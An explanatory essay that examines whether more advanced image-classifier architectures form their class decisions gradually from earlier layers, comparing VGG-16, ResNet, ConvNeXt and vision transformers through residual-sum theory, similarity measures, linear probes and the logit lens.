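# Do more advanced image classifiers build their decisions more gradually from earlier layers?

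## The claim and the networks it concerns

An image classifier is a neural network that takes a picture and gives it one label from a fixed list. The most common list is the 1,000 labels of ImageNet, a collection with about 1.28 million training photographs. The network has many layers, each computing new numbers from the output of the layer before. Early layers respond to edges and patches of colour, and by the last layer the numbers distinguish a red fox from a grey one. A network's architecture is the plan by which its layers connect. One conjecture is that stronger architectures form the class decision gradually, starting in earlier layers, while weaker ones form it abruptly near the end.

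### From pixels to a class

A colour photograph of a red fox, scaled to 224 × 224 pixels, enters a convolutional network as a grid of 224 × 224 positions with three numbers at each, one per colour. Every later representation in the network is also a grid, with a set of channels at each position. A channel is one kind of measurement repeated across the whole picture. In most such networks, later layers have fewer positions and more channels. The layers are grouped into blocks that repeat the same structure, and a run of blocks at one spatial resolution is called a stage.

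At the far end sits the classifier head, a linear map from the last representation to one score per class. If h is the vector that the head reads, the score for class c is

z_c = w_c · h + b_c,

where w_c and b_c are learned weights for that class. These scores are the logits. The network's prediction is the class with the highest logit, and a further step turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating them and dividing by the total. Suppose "red fox" gets a logit of 14 and the runner-up, "kit fox", gets 11. The margin, the true class's logit minus the highest other logit, is then 3, and the network puts red fox at about twenty times the probability of kit fox. A negative margin means a wrong answer.

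An image classifier produces class scores only at its head; the layers before it produce vectors. To claim that a network "has decided" by its twentieth layer, an investigator must therefore fit a new classifier to that layer's output, apply the network's own head to it, or disturb it and measure the effect on the network's final output. Each method gives a depth profile, which plots a measure of the class decision against layer position, and profiles from different methods may disagree.

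### Four ways to arrange the layers

VGG-16 is a plain sequence of layers with no connections that skip any of them, so whatever the first convolution extracts reaches the output only through every later layer. In *Relevance Propagation as Entropic Optimal Transport on Filippov Neural Networks*, Gibaru and Nyiri (2026) describe thirteen convolutions in five stages, followed by three dense layers. A convolution computes each output from a small window of neighbouring positions, here 3 × 3, using the same weights everywhere. Each convolution is followed by a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A pooling step at the end of each stage halves the grid's height and width, so 224 × 224 positions shrink to 7 × 7, while the channels grow from 64 to 512. The dense layers, which connect every input to every output, then produce 4,096, 4,096 and 1,000 numbers. By the sizes Gibaru and Nyiri give,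 the dense layers hold roughly 124 million of the network's 138 million parameters, so the network could do much of its work after the last convolution.

In a ResNet, or residual network, each block computes a change f(x) and adds it to its input x, and a ReLU then sets negative values in the sum to zero. The path that carries x past the block's computation is the residual connection. *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity* (2024) reports that these connections carry simple features from early layers to the final one, while the main branch builds the complex ones. ResNet-50, the version most comparisons use, has 16 blocks in four stages. The last stage outputs 2,048 channels, the representation that *HOLE* (2025), a study of how classes cluster inside networks, examines. Global average pooling then averages each channel over all positions, and the head takes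 the 2,048 averages as input.

ConvNeXt keeps the convolutions, the stages and the residual connections of ResNet and borrows details from transformers. Its opening layer cuts the picture into non-overlapping 4 × 4 squares, where ResNet uses an overlapping 7 × 7 window and a pooling step; both shrink the grid by a factor of four, as *Repeating versus Nonrepeating Fast Radio Bursts* (2025), an astronomy paper that reuses the design, explains. The smallest common version, ConvNeXt-Tiny, has stages of 3, 3, 9 and 3 blocks with 96, 192, 384 and 768 channels. In Gibaru and Nyiri's notation a block turns its input a into

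a + γ ⊙ W₂ GELU(W₁ LN(Da)).

D is a 7 × 7 convolution that treats each channel separately, LN rescales the channels at each position to a common range, W₁ quadruples the number of channels, GELU is a smooth variant of the ReLU, and W₂ restores the original number of channels. The learned vector γ scales the change channel by channel before the block adds it to a. No ReLU follows the addition, so negative values can pass from one block to the next. The network ends with global average pooling, one more normalisation and a linear head. With the standard published weights, ConvNeXt-Tiny labels 82.5% of ImageNet test pictures correctly, against 71.6% for VGG-16. It has about a fifth as many parameters, so a more advanced network is not necessarily a bigger one.

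A vision transformer (ViT) represents a picture as a set of vectors called tokens. ViT-B/16 cuts the picture into a 14 × 14 grid of 16 × 16-pixel patches and turns each patch into a token. It adds one more, the CLS token, which corresponds to no part of the picture. The tokens then pass through twelve blocks with the same structure. Each block has an attention step, in which every token takes in a weighted mixture of the others, and a small dense network applied to each token separately, with a residual connection around each of the two. The number of tokens and their width stay the same throughout, so a ViT has no stages like those of a ResNet. After the last block, the head uses only the CLS token.

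Attention also changes how much of the image an early layer can use. In a ResNet, each position in a low layer draws on only a small neighbourhood of the image, which grows slowly with depth. Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that even the lowest ViT layers contain some attention heads (parallel copies of the attention step) that attend to nearby parts of the image and others that attend to the whole image. A token in the first ViT block can therefore combine information from the fox's ear and tail, which a position in the first ResNet block cannot do.

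The choice between a CLS token and global average pooling affects every later measurement because it determines where the class evidence has to end up. In *The Importance of Phase in Neural Representations*, Yıldırım (2026) took two pictures of different classes and replaced one's channel averages with the other's just before ResNet-50's pooling step. The prediction switched to the other picture's class in 93% of cases, about the network's ordinary accuracy on those classes. The same swap had no effect when made before the last few blocks. In a ViT, altering the patch tokens late in the network can mislead an investigator, because it may have little effect simply because the CLS token has already gathered what the head will read.

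### The conjecture and its parts

The conjecture is that image classifiers with more advanced architectures build their class decisions more gradually and begin earlier in the network. Gradual assembly, the pattern it predicts in strong networks, means that the decision forms in many modest steps, starting early. In the opposite pattern, late consolidation, most of the decision forms in a few layers near the output.

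No published paper seems to state the conjecture in this form, though some come close to one half of it. *How a Model's Architecture and Performance Influences Explainability* (Göller, Amjad and colleagues, 2026) ranks VGG-16, ResNet-50 and ConvNeXt-Tiny by "architectural complexity", meaning structural additions such as residual connections and transformer-inspired elements. It then compares explanations taken at each network's last convolutional layer, which doesn't show how the decision develops across layers. *Comparing the Decision-Making Mechanisms by Transformers and CNNs via Explanation Methods* (2022) finds that in ConvNeXt, and in transformers trained without distillation (that is, without imitating another network's outputs), the decision rests jointly on many patches of the picture, and deleting some of them often only lowers the confidence. This resembles gradual assembly, but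 it concerns how much of the picture a network uses, and a network could use many patches and still form its decision in the last block.

The conjecture combines four claims that can fail separately. The first is that models can be ranked from less to more advanced, though release date, accuracy and structural ingredients may not produce the same ranking. The second is that more advanced models build their decisions in many modest steps instead of a few large ones. The third is that this happens in early layers instead of late ones. The fourth is that the pattern holds across architectures, so a single ViT with a smoother profile than a single ResNet would not establish it.

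ConvNeXt shows why the generalisation needs its own check. *Representation Trajectories Matters* (2026) fitted a linear probe, a new linear classifier on frozen activations, to each block or stage of several networks and combined the probes' votes to classify small images from the 100-class CIFAR-100 set. It measured how much each probe added to the accuracy of the vote, averaged over the possible combinations of probes. For a base-size ViT, the contributions grew gradually with depth. ConvNeXt-Base had nearly all of them in its last two stages, and ResNet-50 was similar, with a smoother rise through the stage before. The difference between the ViT and the ResNet therefore fits the conjecture, but ConvNeXt, which is newer than ResNet and built on it, has contributions that are if anything more concentrated in the late stages. The measure captures how useful a layer's probe is to the combined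 vote, not how the network itself uses that layer, so this result cannot refute the conjecture alone. It is enough to show that a comparison of ViT with ResNet cannot replace a comparison of advanced with basic classifiers.

### Early is not the same as gradual

People often confuse shape with location, and the wording of the conjecture makes this easy to do. Four invented depth profiles for a twelve-block network show the difference. Each number is the percentage of the final margin present after a given block.

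| Invented profile | Block 2 | Block 4 | Block 6 | Block 8 | Block 10 | Block 12 | Reaches half at | Largest single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early start, even steps | 17 | 33 | 50 | 67 | 83 | 100 | block 6 | 8 |
| Early and abrupt | 90 | 92 | 94 | 96 | 98 | 100 | block 2 | 90 |
| Late, in even steps | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 100 | block 10 | 25 |
| Late and abrupt | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 100 | block 12 | 90 |

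If more advanced networks build their decisions more gradually, their profiles should look something like the top row, and those of weaker networks something like the bottom row. Recording only the block at which the profile reaches half would rank the early and abrupt network as the best example of the conjecture, although a single block produces nine tenths of the rise. Recording only the largest step would make a network whose profile stays flat for eight blocks and then climbs evenly look fairly gradual. A fair test needs both numbers and must allow for less tidy profiles, since a real margin can fall from one block to the next or stay negative for most of the network.

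Differences in block count make it harder to compare how gradually networks build their decisions. ResNet-50 has 16 blocks, ViT-B/16 has 12 and ConvNeXt-Base has 36, according to the layer lists in *Extremely coarse learning objectives induce human-aligned representations in AI vision models* (2026). If each network spread its decision evenly across its blocks, each block would supply about 6% of it in the ResNet, 8% in the ViT and 3% in the ConvNeXt. The ConvNeXt would seem the most gradual only because it has more blocks. Comparisons therefore use relative depth, a layer's position as a fraction of the whole network, but this position depends on whether depth is measured in blocks or stages. ConvNeXt-Tiny has half of its 18 blocks in one stage, so its halfway point by blocks differs from its halfway point by stages.

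Yıldırım measured real profiles with some of these features. The main experiment uses two pictures of different classes. At a chosen layer, it keeps the sizes of the first picture's activations, gives them the signs of the second picture's, and finishes the forward pass. In ViT-B/16, the prediction follows the second picture from the first block onward, and more often with depth, up to 91% of cases. In ResNet-50, with the swap made before each block's final ReLU, the prediction almost never follows the second picture until the last few blocks, where the rate rises sharply and reaches 88%. ResNet-50 is late on this measure but early on another. When Yıldırım instead swapped the spatial phase of its activations, which records how a pattern lies across the grid, the prediction followed the second picture in about 70% of cases near block 2.

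The swaps show the form class-relevant information takes at each depth, so neither curve strictly shows when a decision forms. Replacing the whole picture at the input would also redirect the prediction, even though no decision exists there yet. The two networks differ in size, at about 25 and 86 million parameters, and Yıldırım presents them as checks on generality, not as a matched pair.

### Why the answer matters, and five ways to ask

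Explaining a classifier usually begins with choosing a layer. Göller and colleagues drew their heat maps, which mark the image regions that weigh most in a prediction, from the last convolutional layer of all three networks. *Explaining Explainability* (2024), which studies how to find human concepts such as "striped" as directions in a layer's activations, also concentrates on layers near the end, partly because covering every layer of ResNet-50 would take too much computation and partly because later activations may bear more closely on the prediction. This choice loses little when a network forms its decision in its last layers. But when a network builds its decision gradually, a last-layer explanation shows the finished evidence without the layers that produced it. That omission would be worst in the newer networks that people now deploy.

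"Where does the decision form?" breaks down into five questions that an experiment can answer:

- Does the representation change in small steps from one block to the next, or in a few large ones?
- Can a simple classifier read the correct class from an intermediate layer?
- At what depth does the predicted class settle and stop changing?
- How much does each block add to the final score of the class?
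- Which layers does the output depend on, in the sense that disturbing them changes the answer?

None of these can stand in for the rest. In particular, a class can be readable from a layer without the network using it there. *Lab Note* (2026), a short report on the CLS tokens of several vision transformers, tested for this. A linear classifier read the label from the CLS token with gradually increasing accuracy at deeper layers. The experiment then shuffled the CLS tokens among the 128 pictures of a batch at a chosen layer, so that each picture continued with another picture's token. Accuracy fell only when the shuffle came in the last layers. The networks therefore did not need the label information in the early CLS tokens. The experiment left the patch tokens in place, so the result does not show how much of the early processing happens in them.

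## Whether representations change in small steps

The main theoretical reason to expect gradual assembly is the residual connection, which VGG-16 lacks. If x_l is the representation that enters block l, and f_l(x_l) is the change the block adds to it, then

x_{l+1} = x_l + f_l(x_l).

He, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Identity Mappings in Deep Residual Networks*, applied this rule repeatedly and obtained a sum for the last representation:

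x_L = x_0 + f_0(x_0) + f_1(x_1) + … + f_{L−1}(x_{L−1}).

In a residual network, the last representation is a sum that includes the output of every block. The classifier head is linear, so each block's output raises or lowers the score of a class. In a plain network without normalisation and ReLUs, the last representation is a product of weight matrices applied to the input, which can't be split into a separate contribution from each layer.

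The argument for gradual assembly is that all blocks add to one shared representation, each addition is small, and the additions tend to point towards the right class, so the decision accumulates over many blocks. Each of these premises can fail. Even if they all hold, the argument only separates ResNet, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, which all have residual connections, from VGG-16. It does not rank the three against one another. To support the conjecture, the premises would have to hold better for the more advanced of the three.

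### Where the shared representation breaks

The sum is exact only if the residual connection carries x unchanged and nothing alters the result after the addition. ResNet-50 breaks both conditions. *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition* (2015), which introduced the ResNet, puts a ReLU after each addition. Suppose a channel holds 1, one block adds −3 and the next adds 2. The plain sum is 0, but the ReLU turns the intermediate −2 into 0, so the channel ends at 2. Kaiming He and colleagues therefore treat their equations as approximate for this design.

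A larger break occurs between stages. The number of channels grows there, so a learned projection has to convert the old vector to the new length before the addition. Kaiming He and colleagues count three such places in a ResNet for ImageNet and note that the derivation can be taken to apply within each stage. ConvNeXt-Tiny also has three. The projection carries earlier contributions forward, but channel 40 before it and channel 40 after it need not represent the same thing, so the size of the step can't be found by subtracting one representation from the other.

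A plain vision transformer has no stages, so a single sum runs through the whole network. ConvNeXt has an exact sum within each stage because no ReLU follows its additions, while ResNet-50 has only an approximate one. In this respect, the newer designs come closer to a single exact sum. But Kaiming He and colleagues had already moved the ReLU off ResNet's main path in 2016, which lowered the error of a 110-layer version from 6.61% to 6.37% on CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes. They also found that halving both the carried input and the added change in every block raised the error to 12.35%, which shows why designers keep other operations off that path.

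### Refinement within a stage

In *Highway and Residual Networks learn Unrolled Iterative Estimation*, Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber (2016) proposed that the first block of a stage makes a rough estimate of certain features and the later blocks improve it. In their account, the level of abstraction changes only at the next stage, whereas on the older view of deep networks, every layer computes a new and more abstract representation.

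They state the idea as a condition on averages. Let a_i^k be the value of feature i after block k, and A_i the value towards which it converges within the stage. Then, averaged over pictures,

E[a_i^k − A_i] = 0.

Subtracting this equation for one block from the same equation for the next shows that the average change a block makes must also be zero. This requirement is weak, because a block that added 10 to a feature for half the pictures and subtracted 10 for the other half would satisfy it, although none of its changes would be small.

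Greff and colleagues therefore also measured the spread of the errors, using 5,000 ImageNet validation pictures and a trained ResNet-50. The average error was close to zero in the first three stages, and the spread shrank from block to block within each stage. If A_i was the stage's own last output, part of that shrinkage is automatic, because the error at the last block is then zero by definition. In the fourth stage, which consists of the three blocks just before the head, the estimates appeared to be lower than the final values, though the plot's caption describes all stages as close to zero. A systematic rise in the values there would mean that the last blocks do more than refine an estimate.

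Refinement may have little to do with an image's class. For example, Greff and colleagues show the image patches that most excite a single channel in the first stage of a ResNet-50. After the first block, the top nine patches are six bright reflections and three light sources. In later blocks, eight of the nine are reflections, so the channel has improved in small steps at detecting reflections.

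The theory of iterative estimation predicts gradual change within stages and jumps between them. If class-specific features arise mainly in the last stage, ResNet-50 has only three blocks in which to refine them. The theory would then be compatible with decisions that form late in the network.

### Whether the steps help the decision

For the decision to accumulate, the changes must improve the answer. Jastrzębski, Arpit and colleagues (2017), in *Residual Connections Encourage Iterative Inference*, argue that training encourages this. Training minimises a loss, a number that is low when the network gives the right class a high probability. The gradient of the loss with respect to a representation is the direction in which a small change would raise the loss fastest. When a block's change is small, its effect on the loss is approximately the dot product of the change with the gradient. Adding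 these effects from block i to the end gives

Loss(x_L) ≈ Loss(x_i) + Σ f_j(x_j) · ∂Loss/∂x_j, for j = i, …, L−1.

Changes that point against the gradient make the terms negative and lower the final loss. Each block then acts somewhat like a step of gradient descent, but it updates the representation of one picture instead of the network's weights.

The equation constrains the total reduction in loss but not how much each block contributes. Fifty blocks could each lower the loss a little, or one block could account for nearly all of the reduction. Strictly, the derivation also applies only within the last stage, because the head can't take a representation of a different size as input. In earlier stages, a change that points against the gradient helps later computation but may not carry evidence for the class that the head could use directly.

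Jastrzębski and colleagues tested the prediction on four ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, including the 110-layer ResNet, which has 54 blocks in three stages. For each block, they computed the cosine of the angle between the change it makes and the gradient. The cosine is −1 when the change points directly opposite the gradient and 0 when the two are perpendicular. It was negative for all blocks, and more strongly negative for later ones.

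For the last block of the 110-layer network, the cosine between the step and the gradient was about −0.1. This is unlikely to be chance, because the representation there has 4,096 numbers (64 channels on an 8 × 8 grid), and two random directions in a space that large typically have a cosine within about 0.016 of zero. But the square of 0.1 is 0.01, so only about 1% of the step's squared length lies along the gradient. A measure of how far the representation moves therefore mostly captures movement perpendicular to the gradient.

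The steps also varied in size. In the two networks without learned projections between stages, the first block's change was up to twice as long as its input, and changes became smaller relative to the input with depth. The 110-layer network and a wider one, which do have projections, showed the same pattern more weakly. Jastrzębski and colleagues conclude that early blocks tend to learn new representations and later blocks to refine them. The approximation behind the theory holds only for small changes, so in the first two networks it is least reliable in the early blocks, where the conjecture most depends on it.

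Late blocks do fit the idea of gradual refinement. With a classifier attached after each block of the last stage, accuracy rose very gradually from block to block. Over the last five blocks of the 110-layer network, overall accuracy hardly changed, and most of the improvement was on borderline pictures, those for which a shift of less than 10% in probability would flip the answer. Running the last block 20 more times, with its output scaled down, raised accuracy on these pictures from 43% to 53%, but the test set had only about 51 of them, so the gain was about five pictures. These results come from an old architecture, which counts a little against the idea that gradual refinement is characteristic of advanced ones. However, CIFAR pictures are easy, and a network with 54 blocks can spread its changes over many small steps.

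### Equal steps, and what produces them

Li and Papyan (2024) report the most regular progress in *Residual Alignment*, where an image's representations after successive blocks of their trained ResNets are equally spaced along a straight line. To explain this, they approximated each block by a matrix that describes how a small change in the block's input affects its output. The matrix's largest stretching factor was about 1/i at the i-th block, and the directions of greatest stretching agreed across blocks. If a representation has travelled i units along the line, a block that stretches it by 1/i adds one unit. The directions did not align in networks that Li and Papyan trained without residual connections.

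These even steps begin only partway through the network. In a 16-block network trained on CIFAR-10, about ten of the positions are distinguishable and the rest crowd together near the start. Li and Papyan attribute this to the scaling holding only for roughly the last blocks. For inputs on the boundary between classes, they found that the representation grows exponentially instead. If each block stretches it by a half, for instance, the last step covers a third of the final distance. Progress may therefore be most abrupt for the images a network is least certain about.

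The regularity also comes partly from training. Li and Papyan trained their convolutional networks with weight decay, a penalty on the squares of the weights, set to 0.1, where a common CIFAR setting is 0.0005. They report that a large penalty strengthens the pattern. In a simplified version of their mathematical model, suppose the network must stretch a signal by a factor of 2.25. Two blocks that each add half of their input achieve this with a penalty of 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5. A single block would have to add 1.25 times its input, with a penalty of 1.25², or about 1.56. The penalty is therefore smaller when the change is spread across blocks, whatever the architecture. The convolutional networks reached 87% to 89% accuracy on CIFAR-10, below a normally trained ResNet, and Li and Papyan tested neither the full ImageNet nor transformers.

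### Similarity from layer to layer

Comparing networks with different stages and widths calls for a measure that does not subtract one layer from another. Raghu and colleagues used centred kernel alignment (CKA). They passed the same n pictures through a network and, for each layer, made an n × n table of the dot products between the pictures' activations. After centring the tables, so that rows and columns average zero, they compared them. If K and M are the tables for two layers,

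CKA(K, M) = HSIC(K, M) / √(HSIC(K, K) · HSIC(M, M)),

where HSIC multiplies two centred tables entry by entry, adds the products and divides by (n − 1)². The result is 1 when both layers have the same pattern of similarities among pictures, up to scale, and 0 when the patterns are unrelated. Rotating a layer's activations, or multiplying them all by one number, changes nothing.

In the vision transformers (ViTs), almost all pairs of layers had similar representations, including early and late layers. The ResNets divided into stages, with much less similarity between low and high layers. The lower half of a ResNet-50, about 60 layers when its internal steps are counted separately, resembled only the lowest quarter of a large ViT. To test the cause, Raghu and colleagues trained ViTs without the residual connections in one block. The layers before that block were then much less similar to the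 layers after it, and removing the connections from a middle block reduced performance by 4%.

The uniform pattern is weaker evidence of gradual assembly than it seems. If the first and last layers arrange the pictures in much the same way, most of the arrangement was there from the start. The class decision must then lie in the part that changes, which could develop steadily or appear in one block without changing the overall similarity much. Raghu and colleagues caution that CKA reduces each comparison to one number.

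Their measurements on separate tokens suggest that the average hides differences between tokens. For a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, they divided the length of the vector carried by the residual connection by the length of the change added to it. This ratio was higher than in ResNet-50 throughout, so the transformer's relative steps were smaller. In the first half of the network, however, the CLS token changed little while the patch tokens changed a good deal, and in the second half the pattern reversed. The classification head uses only the CLS token, so the vector that determines the class changes mostly in the second half, although evidence for the class may have built up in the patch tokens before then.

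### ConvNeXt's irregular steps

The only convolutional networks that Raghu and colleagues studied were ResNets. Mahaut and Baroni (2026), in *Similarity of Processing Steps in Vision Model Representations*, included ConvNeXt, the newer convolutional design, and it turned out to be the least smooth of their four main models. They measured information imbalance, which tests whether pictures that are neighbours in one representation remain neighbours in another:

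Δ(A → B) ≈ (2/N) ⟨ r^B | r^A = 1 ⟩.

Each of the N pictures has a nearest neighbour in representation A (rank r^A = 1), and that neighbour also has a rank by distance in representation B. The angle brackets stand for the average of these ranks in B. The imbalance is near 0 if every picture has the same nearest neighbour in both representations. If the neighbours in B are random relative to A, the average rank is about N/2 and the imbalance is about 1. With the 10,000 pictures that Mahaut and Baroni used, an imbalance of 0.2 means that the nearest neighbour in A is, on average, about the thousandth nearest in B.

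| Model | Parameters (millions) | Training objective | Pattern across layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| iGPT, a transformer | 1,362 | predict the next pixel | very little change, at most 0.15 between any two layers |
| DINOv2, a vision transformer | 1,136 | self-supervision with distillation, no class labels | smooth, growing with distance between layers |
| ConvNeXt | 350 | classify ImageNet pictures | irregular |
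| ViT | 304 | classify ImageNet pictures | smooth, with middle layers close to late ones |

The imbalance measured against ConvNeXt's middle layer was about 0.2 at layer 5, rose to 0.3 at layer 6, fell below 0.2 at layer 7 and then rose again. The standard deviation of the differences between adjacent layers was at least 0.1 for ConvNeXt and under 0.05 for the other three models. Using more images did not remove the irregularity.

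Such a zigzag is odd in a network whose blocks add small changes to a shared representation. Layer 7 would have to undo part of what layer 6 added to resemble the middle layer more than layer 6 does. ConvNeXt may do this, but activations recorded inside the blocks, before the addition, could also produce a zigzag, because the changes made by successive blocks need not resemble one another. Mahaut and Baroni refer only to "layers", so either explanation is possible.

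Mahaut and Baroni looked for an explanation in the class information. For each ImageNet class, they trained a linear probe at every layer to tell that class from the rest. In iGPT and the ViT, a probe's accuracy mostly changed smoothly with depth. In ConvNeXt, accuracy changed unevenly for many classes. In an extreme case, it reached 100% early, dropped to 50% for a few layers and then kept jumping back up. Accuracy also peaked at different layers for different classes. They conclude that ConvNeXt moves back and forth between specialised layers.

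That conclusion needs some caution. They trained the probes on the ImageNet validation set, which has 50 pictures per class, and tested them on a held-out tenth, so only about five test pictures show any given class. One or two mistakes can therefore change the measured accuracy a lot. All four models were tested this way, so the small samples alone do not explain why ConvNeXt's accuracy changed less smoothly across layers. But when Mahaut and Baroni trained probes on all the classes of three other datasets at once, ConvNeXt's accuracy rose with depth much as the ViT's did. Either the irregularities of single classes cancel in the average, or part of the roughness is noise from small samples.

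The ViT and ConvNeXt are the fairest comparison in the study because they have similar sizes and the same kind of objective. Representations change in less regular steps in ConvNeXt, the newer architecture. This is evidence against a simple rule that representations change more smoothly as architectures advance. The study doesn't include a ResNet, so it doesn't show whether ConvNeXt changes less smoothly than the ResNet it was based on.

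Comparisons among all four models are harder to interpret because their training objectives also differ. In further tests on ConvNeXt, three smaller versions trained to classify had even sharper breaks, with drops of up to 0.9. Two large versions trained without class labels were much smoother, though still less smooth than the ViT and the DINO transformers. One of the two had a slightly altered architecture, and Mahaut and Baroni could not tell whether the amount of data or the training loss made the difference. Even so, comparing a self-supervised ViT with a supervised ConvNeXt could easily lead someone to mistake an effect of training for one of architecture.

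iGPT separates small steps from progress towards a class. It changed least from layer to layer, yet its neighbourhoods had little to do with what the pictures showed. Mahaut and Baroni sorted pictures by the density of edges, the warmth of colours and the roughness of texture. In iGPT's middle layer, 51% of a picture's ten nearest neighbours shared at least one of these categories with it, against about 15% by chance. Agreement with the names people gave the pictures stayed low and was highest in the middle layers. iGPT never learned to classify, so it has no class decision to assemble. It does prove that a representation can change very smoothly without becoming organised by class.

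### A network built to change slowly

If gradual change were a source of strength, forcing it on a network ought to help. Farvardin and Chapman (2026), in *End-to-end Feature Alignment*, built such a network to make its internal features easier to interpret. It has 24 layers, and layer l computes

X_l = ReLU((1 − 1/l) X_{l−1} + (1/l) tanh(F(X_{l−1}))).

F is the layer's ordinary computation, and tanh squeezes its result into the range from −1 to 1. Multiplying both sides by l gives

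l·X_l = ReLU((l − 1)·X_{l−1} + tanh(F(X_{l−1}))).

The rescaled feature l·X_l can therefore change by at most 1 from one layer to the next, and no layer can contribute more than 1/24 of the largest possible final value. A block in an ordinary ResNet has no such limit and can add an update much larger than its input.

The head has no learned weights. For 100 classes the network has 600 channels, and each class's score is the average of its own six channels over all positions. Because the residual connections keep the channels in order, the same six channels in an early layer hold a preliminary version of the evidence for that class. Farvardin and Chapman also tested the slow residual connections with an ordinary linear head and, as a control, the same layers with ordinary connections and an ordinary head.

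| Network and training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | ImageNet-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow connections, averaging head, minimal | 93.13 | 77.03 | 81.78 |
| Slow connections, linear head, minimal | 93.80 | 75.32 | 77.50 |
| Ordinary connections, linear head, minimal | 92.97 | 75.07 | 76.98 |
| ResNet-18, minimal | 93.57 | 73.96 | 77.74 |
| ResNet-50, minimal | 91.50 | 72.45 | 76.76 |
| ResNet-18, standard | 94.89 | 77.31 | 83.44 |
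| ResNet-50, standard | 94.49 | 78.10 | 82.96 |

The figures are percentages of validation images classified correctly. ImageNet-100 is a random selection of 100 ImageNet classes. "Minimal" training leaves out momentum and weight decay, which the standard ResNet recipe includes.

The second and third rows isolate the effect of slow change. With the same linear head, the slow connections raised accuracy by 0.83, 0.25 and 0.52 percentage points. Farvardin and Chapman report no spread over repeated runs, so differences this small could be noise. The larger gains on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100 came with the averaging head. Making representations change gradually seems to have little effect on accuracy, and the best ResNets with standard training remained one to two points ahead.

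Even here, the decision can come late although the representations change slowly. For a picture of a stork, the early maps for the stork class responded to the grass in the background. The network suppressed that response only after layer 9, and from layer 12 the maps agreed closely with a standard heat map of the evidence. For a picture of a shipping crate with a rubbish bin nearby, strong agreement came only around layer 21 of 24. The limit on step size also allows a late reversal. On the rescaled features, one layer can raise one class's score by up to 1/24 and lower a rival's by as much, shifting the margin by up to 0.083. When two classes are closer than that, the last layer alone can change which one scores higher.

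## Whether the class can be read from intermediate layers

A representation can change in small steps without moving towards a class, as in iGPT, so an investigator also needs to know how much class information can be read from each layer. A new classifier trained on a layer's output often gives different results from the network's own head applied to the same layer.

### Two readouts and a rank score

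For the output h_l of layer l, a linear probe computes

p_l = softmax(W_l h_l + b_l),

where softmax is the step that turns logits into probabilities. Each layer gets its own W_l and b_l, and the network itself stays unchanged. High accuracy means that some linear map finds the class in that layer.

The logit lens has no new weights. It applies the head's own W and b to the earlier layer, along with any normalisation that comes before the head:

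z_l = W · LN(h_l) + b.

In a network with an unbroken residual path, the final representation is h_l plus the outputs of all later blocks. The lens therefore gives the logits the network would produce if those blocks added nothing. High accuracy means h_l already represents the class in a form the head can use.

Suppose the difference between a red fox and a kit fox lies in channel 10 after block 6, but the head's weights for the two classes differ only in channel 40. A probe would tell the foxes apart, but the lens would not, because later blocks would still have to move the difference to channel 40. Apart from the normalisation, the lens is one of the linear maps a probe could have learned, so a well-trained probe should do at least as well on the same layer. *Lab Note* applied both readouts to the CLS tokens of a ViT-B/16 and found a substantial gap, which suggests the form of the label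 information changes from layer to layer.

Accuracy counts only the pictures for which the right class comes first. Vilas, Schaumlöffel and Roig (2023), in *Analyzing Vision Transformers for Image Classification in Class Embedding Space*, used a score based on rank instead. If k of the C classes have a higher logit than the right class, its identifiability is

r = 1 − k/C.

With 1,000 classes, r is 1 when the right class is ranked first and 0.95 when 50 classes are ranked above it. A random ordering gives an r of about 0.5 on average. The shuffling experiment in the same lab note showed that a network may not use the information a readout can extract.

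### Probes on ResNet-50

Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, introduced the method and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points in a network. They first had to explain why accuracy can rise with depth at all. A layer computes its output from the layer before, so it can't contain more information about the class than that layer did. In symbols, if X leads to Y and Y leads to Z, then

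I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; Y),

where I is the mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Their example is a photograph of a lion and a printout of its file as hexadecimal digits. The digits hold at least as much information, but only the photograph would warn a person in time. A probe measures how accessible the class is to a linear map, and this can increase while information is lost. Training puts direct pressure on the last layer alone to make the classes linearly separable, so any separability in earlier layers is a by-product.

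Alain and Bengio placed a probe after each of the 16 blocks of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. To keep the probes small, they averaged each channel over all positions. The accuracies below are calculated from the probes' error rates on validation images.

| Stage | Channels | Probe accuracy after each block (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 6, 11, 12 |
| 2 | 512 | 13, 18, 21, 24 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 23, 31, 33, 38, 43, 49 |
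| 4 | 2,048 | 59, 61, 69 |

A probe on the input scored 1%. Accuracy then rose at every block except the first of stage 3, where it fell by one point. The largest gain at any block was 10 points, and the last three blocks together added 20 of the final 69 points. By this measure, ResNet-50, which counts as one of the weaker designs under the conjecture, gained most of its accuracy before the last three blocks, though it passed half its final accuracy only at block 11.

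The same experiment on Inception v3, a convolutional network with parallel branches, showed a similarly smooth rise. Inception v3 has no residual connections, so a class can become readable gradually without them. Both networks are older than ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, which is evidence against gradual readability being a sign of an advanced architecture.

### Vision transformers and the choice of token

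Raghu and colleagues compared probes on ViTs and ResNets. They trained each probe on only ten ImageNet pictures per class, using regularised least squares with a target of +1 for the right class and −1 for every other class. Least squares has an exact solution, so differences between layers can't come from stopping a probe's training too soon.

When all the networks were pre-trained on JFT-300M, a private Google collection of about 300 million labelled pictures, probes at intermediate layers were much more accurate for the larger ViTs than for the ResNets. This is the most direct evidence from probes that the class becomes readable earlier in ViTs, the newer design. It doesn't show whether the two designs also reach different shares of their final accuracy at the same depth. For example, a network with 30% accuracy halfway through and 60% at the end has made the same relative progress by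 the midpoint as one with 40% and 80%.

Training data also had a large effect. Two large ViTs, ViT-L/16 and ViT-H/14, reached accuracy 30 percentage points higher in their middle layers after pre-training on JFT-300M than after training on ImageNet alone. Comparing a ViT pre-trained on JFT-300M with a ResNet trained on ImageNet could therefore show a large difference in the middle layers that has little to do with architecture.

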